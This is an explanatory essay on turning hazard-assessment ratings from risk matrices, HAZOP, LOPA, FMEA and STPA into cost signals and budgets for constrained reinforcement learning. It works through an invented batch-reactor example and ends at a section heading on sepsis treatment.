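# Turning hazard assessments into numerical cost signals for constrained AI agents

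## Hazard ratings and constrained learning

A hazard assessment is a written list of the ways a system could do harm. Safety engineers write one for a chemical plant, an aircraft or a weapon, and they usually rate each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how often to expect it. Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, by trial and error, to do a task well while keeping a second quantity, the cost of its unsafe behaviour, under a limit. The engineers' ratings are words, or numbers that stand for words ("major", "unlikely", category 4). To train a controller that respects the hazards they have found, someone has to convert these ratings into a numerical cost for each unsafe event and a limit on the total.

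Machine learning research offers little guidance on turning hazard assessments into numerical cost signals. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. They noted that experts in the application often have to find the right reward values. In a plant or a defence programme, those experts may well have a hazard assessment already, so it is the obvious place to look for the numbers.

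### What the ratings mean

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm if nobody controls it. *System Safety* (US Department of Defense, 2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, distinguishes this condition from the harmful event, which it calls a mishap. If someone slips on oil on a workshop floor, the oil is the hazard and the fall is the mishap. People often name a hazard after the mishap it leads to ("seal leak", "runaway reaction"), which causes few problems as long as everyone remembers that the ratings describe the mishap.

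Severity is how bad the harm is if the event happens. Likelihood is how often engineers expect the event, usually per year, given the safeguards they assume to be in place. For example, if a relief valve stops 99 out of 100 overpressures from bursting a vessel, the estimated likelihood of a burst is a hundred times higher if the analyst leaves out the valve.

The expected loss from an event is its frequency multiplied by the loss each time it happens. An accident that costs $50,000 and happens once in five years has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Since expected losses are amounts of money per unit of time, it makes sense to add two of them or to say that one is three times the other.

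Many assessments do not calculate expected loss and instead use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories along one side, severity categories along the other, and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found such tables in work on terrorism, highway construction, office buildings and climate change, with national and international standards encouraging their spread. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Risk Matrices*, advises that each axis typically has three to eight bands, which an organisation may define in words alone or in figures. Each cell may contain a descriptor such as "High", a class from A to D, a score from 1 to 20, or a rate of loss such as £45,000 per year.

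The American standard has four severity categories. A mishap counts as catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The next category down starts at a loss of $1 million and the one below that at $100,000. Catastrophic is category 1 and negligible is category 4, so the numbers fall as the harm grows. Many other matrices number their categories the opposite way. Either convention works for reading off a priority, because the number is only a label for a row.

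A risk score is the number a matrix or formula assigns to a hazard. The most common formula multiplies the severity category by the likelihood category, with 1 as the lowest on each axis, so a hazard in severity category 3 and likelihood category 4 scores 12. The score multiplies category numbers rather than dollars and events per year, so it is not an expected loss, even though both are a severity times a likelihood.

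The scores may be good enough for their original purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix as a coarse way to decide which safety issues need attention first, and warns that it is not effective for understanding absolute risk. An engineer reading the table can also notice when two hazards with the same score don't deserve the same effort, and adjust for it, but a learning algorithm that takes the score as a cost cannot.

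### How a constrained learner works

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, through repeated attempts at a task, called episodes. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and then receives a number (the reward) and the next state. In a chemical plant, the state might be a set of temperatures and pressures, the action a change in coolant flow, and the reward the value of the product made in that minute. The agent picks actions using a policy, a rule that links states to actions and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely.

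The standard way of adding safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Besides the reward, each step now yields a second number, the cost, which is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. The rule that assigns it is the cost function. The designer also chooses a budget *d*. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns per episode on average, and C(π) for the total cost it runs up per episode on average. The problem is then:

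maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ *d*.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition that allows several cost functions, each with its own limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a ceiling on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted kind of limit and builds a set of simulated test tasks around it. Other kinds are possible, such as a limit that must hold at every step.

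These terms correspond closely to the engineers' vocabulary. If an episode is a year of operation and the cost of each accident is its loss in dollars, then C(π) is the expected yearly loss from all hazards combined, and *d* is the largest expected yearly loss that the owner will accept. However, the accident frequencies in C(π) depend on the policy, so the engineers' figures apply only to the extent that the agent runs the plant as they assumed.

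A budget on average cost also puts no limit on the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, though one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, make the general point that the expected total is a reasonable criterion only for someone concerned with a large number of runs. That may be true of an operator with many small plants, but probably not of one with a single large plant.

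To solve the constrained problem, many algorithms turn it into an unconstrained one with a penalty. They form what mathematicians call the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0,

in which the new quantity λ is the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the best policy for this expression is simply the best policy for an agent that earns, at each step, the reward minus λ times the cost. So the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy against the penalised reward, then measures the average cost and moves λ by a small multiple of C(π) − *d*, never letting it go below zero. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 35 and a step size of 0.01, λ goes up by 0.1. If the cost comes in under budget, λ comes down.

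Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier, λ, as the "price" of violating the constraint. It is the amount of reward the learner forfeits per unit of cost. Economists call the same idea a shadow price. In an example from *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011), a factory has limited machine hours, and a multiplier of one euro means that one more hour would bring in one more euro of profit, which is also the most the manager should pay for it. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on automated search under limits of time and text length, gives the corresponding result for constrained Markov decision processes: under the usual regularity conditions, the best multiplier equals the gain in attainable reward per unit of extra budget. For a controller whose reward is in dollars of product and whose cost is in points, λ = 300 would mean that one more point of budget is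 worth $300 of product. If the most profitable policy already stays within the budget, λ is zero.

In practice, the multiplier can be less stable, and the cost limit less binding, than the theory suggests. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the multiplier lagged behind the cost during training, so both oscillated and the agent repeatedly exceeded its limit. Agents can also exceed the limit after training. When Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies through a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the policies from three of the five standard algorithms they tested had mean costs of 47 to 52.

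If a designer changes the units of cost, for example from dollars to thousands of dollars, every cost and the budget are multiplied by the same positive number *k*. The condition C(π) ≤ *d* becomes *k*C(π) ≤ *kd*, which exactly the same policies satisfy. Their rewards have not changed, so the best policy is also the same. Only the Lagrange multiplier changes, from λ to λ/*k*. Costs of 8 and 12 with a budget of 40 therefore pose the same problem as costs of 2 and 3 with a budget of 10. The choice of units doesn't matter, but the ratios of the costs to one another and to the budget do.

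Stooke and colleagues observe that rescaling rewards, like rescaling costs, changes the multiplier but not the best policy. The choice of units can still affect how well an algorithm finds that policy. When they multiplied the rewards of a navigation task by 10 and by one tenth, training went very differently, because a multiplier that starts from the same place and moves at the same speed takes far longer to reach a large value than a small one. Balancing the sizes of the reward and cost terms in each update made training nearly identical across the whole range of reward scales.

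### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A simpler method is to subtract a fixed penalty for accidents from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

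In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the research paper behind that announcement, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that no one can check, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that below some level, reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a budget can express this limit but a plain penalty cannot. A cost function for striking a human can also be reused whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

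Ray and colleagues report that the main criticism of their approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and an error in it produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward would. They reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from human data. That may be so, but the criticism is stronger for a designer who starts from a list of hazards. OpenAI said in its announcement that the designer need not pick trade-offs, which is right for one kind of accident with one acceptable rate. When two kinds of accident share a budget, however, someone must still decide how much each counts relative to the other, because the algorithm finds how to weigh cost against reward but takes the relative weights of the accidents from the cost function.

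The common benchmarks mostly avoid the difficulty of weighing one hazard against another. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released, the default cost is 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so knocking over a fragile vase and driving into a danger zone have the same cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues also combined all of a task's safety requirements into one constraint. Some of the tasks from Tomilin and colleagues have graded costs, which grow as a robot goes deeper into a hazardous region or climbs further above a height limit. These cost rules are reasonable for comparing algorithms, where any fixed rule will do, but they don't help an engineer decide how many seal leaks are as bad as one explosion.

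### A batch reactor with four hazards

In a hypothetical plant, a learned controller runs a batch reactor, a vessel that the plant fills, heats, stirs and empties one load at a time. The controller sets the feed rate, stirring speed and cooling, and its reward is the value of the product. Engineers have rated the hazards on two five-band scales. The monetary band limits of $100,000 and above match those in the American military standard.

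| Band | Severity: loss per event | Likelihood: events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $10,000 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | $100,000 to $1 million | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | above $10 million | above 1 |

The example has four hazards. In a foam-over, froth rises out of the vessel and into the pipework. In a seal leak, material escapes where the stirrer's shaft enters the vessel. In a runaway reaction, the contents make heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the extra heat speeds up the reaction further. In a relief discharge, high pressure opens the safety valve and part of the batch escapes through it. Because the example is invented, we know each hazard's true loss and frequency as well as its ratings.

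| Hazard | Loss per event | Events per year | Severity band | Likelihood band | Risk score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-over | $90,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 8 | $81,000 |
| Seal leak | $110,000 | 0.11 | 3 | 4 | 12 | $12,100 |
| Runaway reaction | $9 million | 0.009 | 4 | 2 | 8 | $81,000 |
| Relief discharge | $1.1 million | 0.0011 | 4 | 2 | 8 | $1,210 |

The last two columns disagree badly. The seal leak has the highest score, but its expected loss is less than a sixth of the foam-over's. The runaway reaction and the relief discharge are in the same cell of the matrix, but one has about 67 times the expected loss of the other. Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it, and multiplying the band numbers adds further distortion. The foam-over and the runaway reaction match in both columns, but no average will show that the foam-over is a nuisance in most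 years while the runaway reaction is a disaster about once in 110 years.

This affects how a constrained learner behaves. Suppose the designer sets the charge per event so that each hazard, occurring at its assessed frequency, adds its score to the yearly cost. (Charging the full score at every event would count likelihood twice, because the score already includes it.) The total is 36 points, and the owner sets the budget at 30, a cut of one sixth. The controller can halve the seal leaks by stirring more slowly or halve the foam-overs by feeding more slowly, and either change reduces output by the same amount. Slower stirring removes 6 points, which meets the budget, while slower feeding removes only 4. A well-trained controller will therefore stir slowly, and the plant's expected loss will fall from $175,310 a year to $169,260, or about 3.5%.

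If the designer instead charges in dollars and asks for the same cut of one sixth, about $29,200, slow stirring saves far too little, at $6,050. Slow feeding saves $40,500, which is more than enough, so the controller will choose that. The algorithm is the same and works correctly in both cases. Changing the units would not fix the first version, because the problem is the proportions between the charges.

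An owner who had the last column and was content with averages could use it directly. But some matrices define their bands only in words, and an assessment built on one of those gives the designer only the band labels and perhaps a score. The question is whether such ratings can ever set the charges in the right proportions and, where they cannot, what the designer has to add.

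## What hazard analyses in process safety record

The method engineers use for a hazard assessment partly determines whether it can provide cost signals in the right proportions. A hazard and operability study records mostly words and category numbers. Layer of protection analysis records frequencies per year, failure mode and effects analysis records a product of three scores, and system-theoretic process analysis records no ratings at all.

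### A HAZOP on the cooling line

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, grew out of work at Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s, and IEC 61882:2016 is the international guide to it. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017), a review for the oil and gas industry, describes it as structured brainstorming by a team from different disciplines.

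The team first divides the plant into nodes, sections small enough to discuss one at a time. In the batch reactor, one node could be the line that carries cooling water to the jacket around the vessel. The team writes down what the node is for (to keep water flowing whenever a batch is reacting) and picks a parameter such as flow, temperature or pressure. It then combines the parameter with each guide word from a short list: no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse, other than. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no coolant flow". The team skips combinations that are physically impossible.

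For each remaining deviation the team looks for causes and follows each cause to its consequence. The pump may stop, or dirt may block the strainer that filters the water. Either way the jacket no longer removes enough heat and the batch can run away. Wu and Lind note that the team normally assumes at this stage that active protection, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown, fails to work. It then lists the safeguards and recommends any further action, saying who should take it and when. If the company uses a risk matrix, the team also rates each row. For the invented reactor, the worksheet might contain these two:

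| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Severity band | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coolant flow | Pump stops | Runaway reaction | Operator stops the feed when the temperature alarm sounds | 4 | 2 |
| Less coolant flow | Dirt blocks the strainer | Runaway reaction | Operator stops the feed when the temperature alarm sounds | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the pump stops 0.05 times a year, the strainer blocks 0.04 times a year, and the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten. The two rows then have frequencies of 0.005 and 0.004 a year, which add up to the 0.009 given earlier for the runaway reaction.

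The likelihood ratings hold only with the alarm in place. Without it, the event in each row would be ten times as frequent, which would move the row to likelihood band 3 and raise its score from 8 to 12. The ratings also depend on how the plant is run. If a learned controller kept the batch so close to the alarm temperature that the alarm sounded every day, the operator would probably take it less seriously and could miss five alarms in ten instead of one, but the worksheet would not show the change.

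The severity rating usually describes the worst credible outcome, which may be much worse than the usual one. Benamrane, Ouazraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Assessment of Thermal Runaway Risk in a Chemical Reactor*, carried out a HAZOP on a polyethylene reactor in Skikda, Algeria. Their row for "less coolant flow" lists pump failure, electrical failure and a restricted line as causes, and runaway as a consequence. They then traced what happens as each safeguard works or fails. If the first safeguard works, the reaction stops, at a cost of about $79,000, and if all of them fail, the reactor ruptures, at a cost of about $3.6 million. A designer who penalized the learner for a rupture every time the cooling failed would set the penalty at about 45 times the cost of a stopped reaction.

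In 2025, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published a list of ten common oversights in process hazard analyses. The first is stopping at overpressure. A team that records "high pressure in vessel" as the consequence, without considering that the vessel could burst and harm people nearby, will rate the severity too low.

Each row of the worksheet is a scenario, a path from one cause to one consequence, so the number of rows depends on how finely the team divides the causes. The runaway reaction scored 8 as a single hazard, but its two rows score 8 each, or 16 together. If the team divided the same 0.009 a year among ten causes of 0.0009 each, every row would fall to likelihood band 1 and score 4, for a total of 40. The expected loss is $81,000 a year in all three cases. If a designer uses each row's score as a cost, the total cost therefore depends partly on how many rows the team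 wrote.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to an underwater robot that finds and enters a dock. It suggests that a hazard listed under several nodes, such as an erratic trajectory, may occur more often and so deserve a higher priority. That may be right when the nodes represent separate sources of trouble, but dividing the system into smaller nodes can also increase the number of rows in which a hazard appears.

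### Layers of protection

After a HAZOP, the team is often unsure whether a serious scenario has enough safeguards. They can use a simple calculation called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide. The analyst takes one scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. The result is the frequency of the harmful outcome, which the analyst compares with a target.

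Take a reactor with better protection than the one above. Its cooling fails 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and a separate automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a runaway from this cause is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target for so severe a scenario is 0.00001 a year, the team has a further factor of 10 to find. It could add another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or make the cooling fail less often. If the new safeguard is automatic, its design falls under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. The target resembles a learner's budget, but it limits how often one scenario may happen rather than the total cost of all of them.

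A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is more useful to a designer than a risk score because it estimates how often an accident would occur. Multiplying that frequency, such as 0.0001 a year, by the loss in dollars gives an expected annual loss. However, the frequency is correct only if the safeguards fail independently of one another.

The Algerian study illustrates how much a result can depend on assuming that safeguards fail independently. Benamrane and colleagues multiplied 0.1 cooling failures a year by the failure probabilities of five safeguards, which ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0475. The result was 4.49 × 10⁻¹² ruptures a year, or one in about 220 billion years, against a company limit of 10⁻⁵ a year. The five safeguards can't be fully independent, because the paper describes a pressure switch that links the last two, a safety valve and a rupture disc. If a shared fault, such as a power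 cut, disabled all five in one cooling failure out of a million, there would be at least 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year, more than 20,000 times the published figure.

This error would hardly matter to the company, since 10⁻⁷ is still well below its limit and it would still need no more safeguards. It would matter more to a designer who used the numbers as weights. Benamrane and colleagues value the risk of rupture at $0.00002 a year and the risk of stopped reactions at $7,877 a year. A learner trained with yearly figures like these as weights would have almost no reason to avoid a rupture. A learned controller could also be a shared fault itself, if the same program that lets the temperature rise is supposed to cut off the feed.

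### Failure modes and unsafe control actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually starts from a component or a step in a procedure and lists the ways it can fail. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), on its use in children's hospital wards, gives the usual order of work. A team maps the process, lists the failure modes with their causes and effects, scores them, and chooses corrective actions. The score is the risk priority number:

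risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Each factor usually runs from 1 to 10, so the product runs from 1 to 1,000. Occurrence corresponds to likelihood. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. For a coolant pump that wears out slowly, a team might give 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which multiply to 120. If the plant then installs a flow meter and the detection score falls to 2, the product falls to 48. As with a matrix score, the factors are ordinal, so 120 does not mean two and a half times the risk of 48.

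Teams use the number to decide which failures to work on. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failure modes separately, and the team then discussed the differences until it agreed. The team worked on every failure with a number of 100 or more, partly because this left a manageable list, so the threshold reflects its capacity as well as the harm it expected.

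System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe five steps. The analysts define the accidents and hazards they want to prevent and draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to which equipment and what information comes back. They then identify unsafe control actions, work out how each could come about, and write safety requirements to prevent it. There are four types of unsafe control action, and a batch reactor could have an example of each:

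| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the batch reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | It leaves the coolant flow unchanged as the temperature climbs |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | It feeds reactant while the stirrer is stopped |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It raises the coolant flow after the reaction has outpaced the jacket |
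| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | It cuts the cooling while unreacted material remains |

The second example leads to a requirement such as "the controller must not open the feed valve while the stirrer is stopped". Engineers can check this from two signals the plant already has, which makes STPA a promising source of conditions to penalise. Researchers have used it that way for a learned drone controller. But none of the five steps requires engineers to estimate a probability or compare hazards, so the relative weights of the penalties have to come from another source.

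Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues argue that modelling operation alone is too narrow, since a learned component may fail because of its training or its data, and analysts cannot see those causes by watching it operate. In a constrained learner, a badly proportioned cost function would be one such cause.

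### How far teams agree

All these methods rely on judgement, so a second team might produce different ratings for the same plant. A European project tested this between 1998 and 2001 by having seven experienced teams, including consultants, research institutes and a regulator, analyse the same ammonia storage site (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams had the same documents, one visit to the site and a shared set of answers to their questions. Each team made its own list of accidents and also analysed a common set, and six of the seven estimated frequencies for the common set.

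The estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, they ran from 0.00000002 to 0.0004 a year. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about the plant. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and others assumed the whole year, which alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 400. The length of pipe they considered ranged from 10 to 900 metres. When the project fixed the length at 10 metres and the use at 8,000 hours a year, the highest estimate was only about six times the lowest. A learned controller may itself be free to change how long a pipe is in use, how often a truck unloads and how many tanks are full.

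The way a team divided the causes also had a large effect on its estimate. For the arm that connects an ammonia truck to the plant, the estimates still differed by a factor of 14,000 after the project had fixed the assumptions. One team had split the event into four causes: a mechanical rupture, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Failure data existed only for the first, and the team's guesses for the other three made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and say that without it the spread would have been one or two orders of magnitude. But the team wasn't obviously wrong, because trucks do sometimes drive off too soon, and an estimate based only on mechanical rupture leaves that out.

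The teams agreed much better on the order of the accidents. In their original figures, all six teams that estimated frequencies rated the rupture of a truck's tank as the least frequent of the accidents they had in common, and four rated the failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident required. Its ranking was close to the reverse, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this to the method, because counting barriers ignores how good each one is. The order was therefore fairly robust among teams that used similar methods, but a learner needs the ratios, on which they disagreed widely.

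The teams' severity estimates also varied, often because they had different events in mind. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Their estimates of how far a concentration lethal to 1% of people would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues also found that teams used words such as "catastrophic" and "likely" differently, and that several teams redefined their categories from one project to the next.

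Most of the teams shortened their lists by dropping every accident in the lowest consequence category, however frequent. This made sense for finding accidents that could do damage beyond the site, but it can leave large expected losses out of a cost function. In the batch reactor, a small leak that costs $9,000 and happens ten times a year would be in severity band 1, so a team that screened this way would drop it. Its expected loss is $90,000 a year, more than that of the runaway reaction.

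Two other comparisons suggest that teams often disagree about which hazards exist. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Some of this may reflect real differences between sites, since they acknowledge that plants are rarely identical. Site differences cannot explain the disagreement in Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, where two hospital teams each carried out an FMEA on the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and their risk priority numbers led them to different priorities.

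Members of the same team also disagree, although the finished worksheet rarely shows it. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, staff scored 34 failure modes individually before they met. For 17 of these, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. The team then discussed the scores and agreed on one figure for each rating. A designer who wants to know how uncertain a rating is can ask for the individual scores from before the meeting, if anyone kept them.

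### Worksheets written by language models

HAZOPs take teams of specialists many hours of meetings, so engineers have begun to use language models to draft them. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a system that produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, intended as a first draft for experts. They could not measure its accuracy against industrial studies because few are available, so they relied on expert opinion.

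Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant diagram and instructions, then compared their output with an expert's worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a row can evidently resemble an expert's without describing something that could happen. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow. One of the models was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out an STPA on their own.

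Newer models still have trouble with ratings, the part of the worksheet that matters most for a cost function. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly, but they also had to assign each case a risk class under ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, based on how severe the harm is, how often the car is in the situation and how easily the driver can control it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally, the best model scored 0.261. Misjudging how easily a driver could control the car was a major source of error.

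In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source chemical engineering project, AI agents filled in every rating on a HAZOP worksheet for an ammonia plant. The HAZOP has 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, with 104 ratings on a five-by-five matrix that the project assumed. The agents rated 59 of the 104 as high or very high. The project marks every entry as a proposal because no HAZOP team has met to review them. Copying the ratings into a cost function without that status would train a controller on judgements that no engineer has accepted.

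## Turning a written hazard into a measurable cost

A hazard worksheet describes harm in phrases such as "pump stops, runaway reaction". Before a learner can use a phrase like this, the designer must decide what to measure during training and how large a cost to assign each time it happens. Either decision can be wrong even if every rating on the worksheet is accurate.

### Charging for the loss

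A constrained learner's expected cost already contains a frequency. If a policy π causes foam-overs f₁(π) times a year on average and runaways f₂(π) times a year, and the designer charges c₁ and c₂ for each event, then the expected yearly cost is

C(π) = f₁(π) × c₁ + f₂(π) × c₂,

with a further term for every other hazard. Nobody has to give the algorithm the frequencies. It runs the policy, the events happen as often as they happen, and the charges add up.

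Suppose the designer sets the cost signal for each event equal to its risk score. In the batch reactor, the foam-over and the runaway reaction both score 8, and both have an expected loss of $81,000 a year. Foam-overs happen 0.9 times a year, so they add 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 points a year to the learner's total. Runaways happen 0.009 times a year and add 8 × 0.009 = 0.072 points. Foam-overs therefore add 100 times as many points as runaways, despite the equal expected losses, because likelihood is counted twice, once in the score and again in the number of events.

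This guides the learner poorly, because preventing one foam-over in a hundred saves it 0.072 points a year, the same as preventing every runaway. To the owner, though, preventing the foam-overs is worth $810 a year and preventing the runaways is worth $81,000.

Better estimates don't solve the problem. If the designer knows the true expected yearly losses and charges $81,000 for each event of either kind, the yearly costs are $72,900 and $729, still a factor of 100 apart. Charging the expected yearly loss at every event counts frequency twice, so the yearly cost is proportional to the square of the frequency and the learner neglects rarer hazards more. Charging the loss from one event instead gives the right yearly total.

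| Charge for each event | Yearly cost of foam-overs | Yearly cost of runaways |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 7.2 points | 0.072 points |
| Expected loss per year | $72,900 | $729 |
| Loss per event | $81,000 | $81,000 |

A designer could also divide each score by the assessed frequency, which is effectively the method used in the earlier example of slow stirring and slow feeding. This avoids the double counting but leaves the score's proportions wrong.

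The likelihood estimates are still useful for checking the simulator. If the engineers expect a runaway once in 110 years under the current operating procedure, and the simulator produces one every 10 years under the same procedure, either the simulator or the assessment is wrong. The designer should find out which before training starts.

### Charging for precursors

A charge of $9 million for each runaway is right on average, but the learner will seldom see it. At 0.009 runaways a year, about four simulations in ten that cover 100 years contain no runaway at all, and in those the learner pays nothing however recklessly it ran the reactor. The designer can instead charge for a precursor, a measurable condition that comes before harm and makes it more likely. The charge should then be

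loss from the harm × probability of the harm given the precursor.

In the cooling-line worksheet, the cooling fails 0.09 times a year, and the operator misses one alarm in ten. Each cooling failure therefore has a one in ten chance of becoming a $9 million runaway, so the right charge for it is $900,000. The yearly total is still 0.09 × $900,000 = $81,000, but the learner now receives a signal ten times as often.

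The weak point is the probability, which holds only while the plant runs as it did when the engineers estimated it. The controller described earlier sets off the alarm every day, perhaps because hotter batches yield more product. Suppose the operator therefore comes to miss five alarms in ten. The learner still pays $81,000 a year for cooling failures, but the expected loss from runaways is now five times that, 0.09 × 0.5 × $9 million = $405,000 a year.

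The error can go the other way with a different precursor. In the original plant, the alarm sounds only when the cooling fails, so a designer who charges for alarms would also set the charge at $900,000 each. A controller that sets off the alarm every day would then be charged about $329 million a year, some 800 times the real expected loss. Almost all of these alarms are harmless, so the right charge for each has fallen to about $1,110. The $900,000 charge would keep the controller away from the alarm temperature, but might also sacrifice a lot of product for very little safety.

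A designer can reduce both errors by training the controller, running it in the simulator, counting how often the precursor now leads to harm, correcting the cost assigned to the precursor, and training again. This works only if the simulator models the changes the controller causes. If the simulated operator always misses one alarm in ten, for example, the simulator can't show whether the controller has changed that rate.

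In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) call precursors leading indicators, meaning warning signs that a system is moving towards danger, whereas lagging indicators record accidents that have already happened. They point out that defining a leading indicator requires some understanding of how the learner behaves, and the alarm example shows why. They warn that over-protective costs and rewards may leave little benefit in using a learner, while overly liberal ones could greatly increase the risk. They also suggest that excessive constraints can make a system less safe, because a learner that never does anything wrong may not learn what safe behaviour is.

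Bragg and Habli present the choice as an open challenge and give no rule for making it. Prices in dollars at least give a definite meaning to their terms "over-protective" and "too liberal". A charge is over-protective if it exceeds the loss multiplied by the probability of harm, and too liberal if it is less.

Precursor costs are common in driving research, where collisions are rare but near misses are easy to measure. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines the risk at each moment as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, the same product as above. The risk of a planned path is the highest risk at any moment along it. Taking the maximum avoids counting one possible collision repeatedly as two cars approach each other, but a path with five dangerous moments can then count the same as a path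 with one.

*BAP-SRL* (2026), on driving through intersections, also multiplies probability by harm. It uses a formula in which the probability rises steeply as the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would meet, approaches zero. It measures harm by how much the collision would change the velocity of the learner's own car. That may be reasonable for two cars of similar weight, but a car that hits a cyclist barely slows down, so the collision would count as mild. The 2025 paper avoids this by estimating the risk to each party separately.

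Some designs assign a cost to both the precursor and the accident. *BAP-SRL* does this so that the learner gets a useful signal before any collision. *CARGO* (2026), on groups of cooperating cars, gives each car a cost for collisions and a cost for short times to collision, weights the two, and puts one limit on their sum. This can count the same loss twice. In the reactor, charging $900,000 for each cooling failure and another $9 million for each runaway adds up to $162,000 a year, twice the true figure. Halving both charges brings the total back to $81,000, as does multiplying them by any other two weights that add up to one. A designer who picks the weights because training goes well with them has no reason to expect them to add up to one.

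### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

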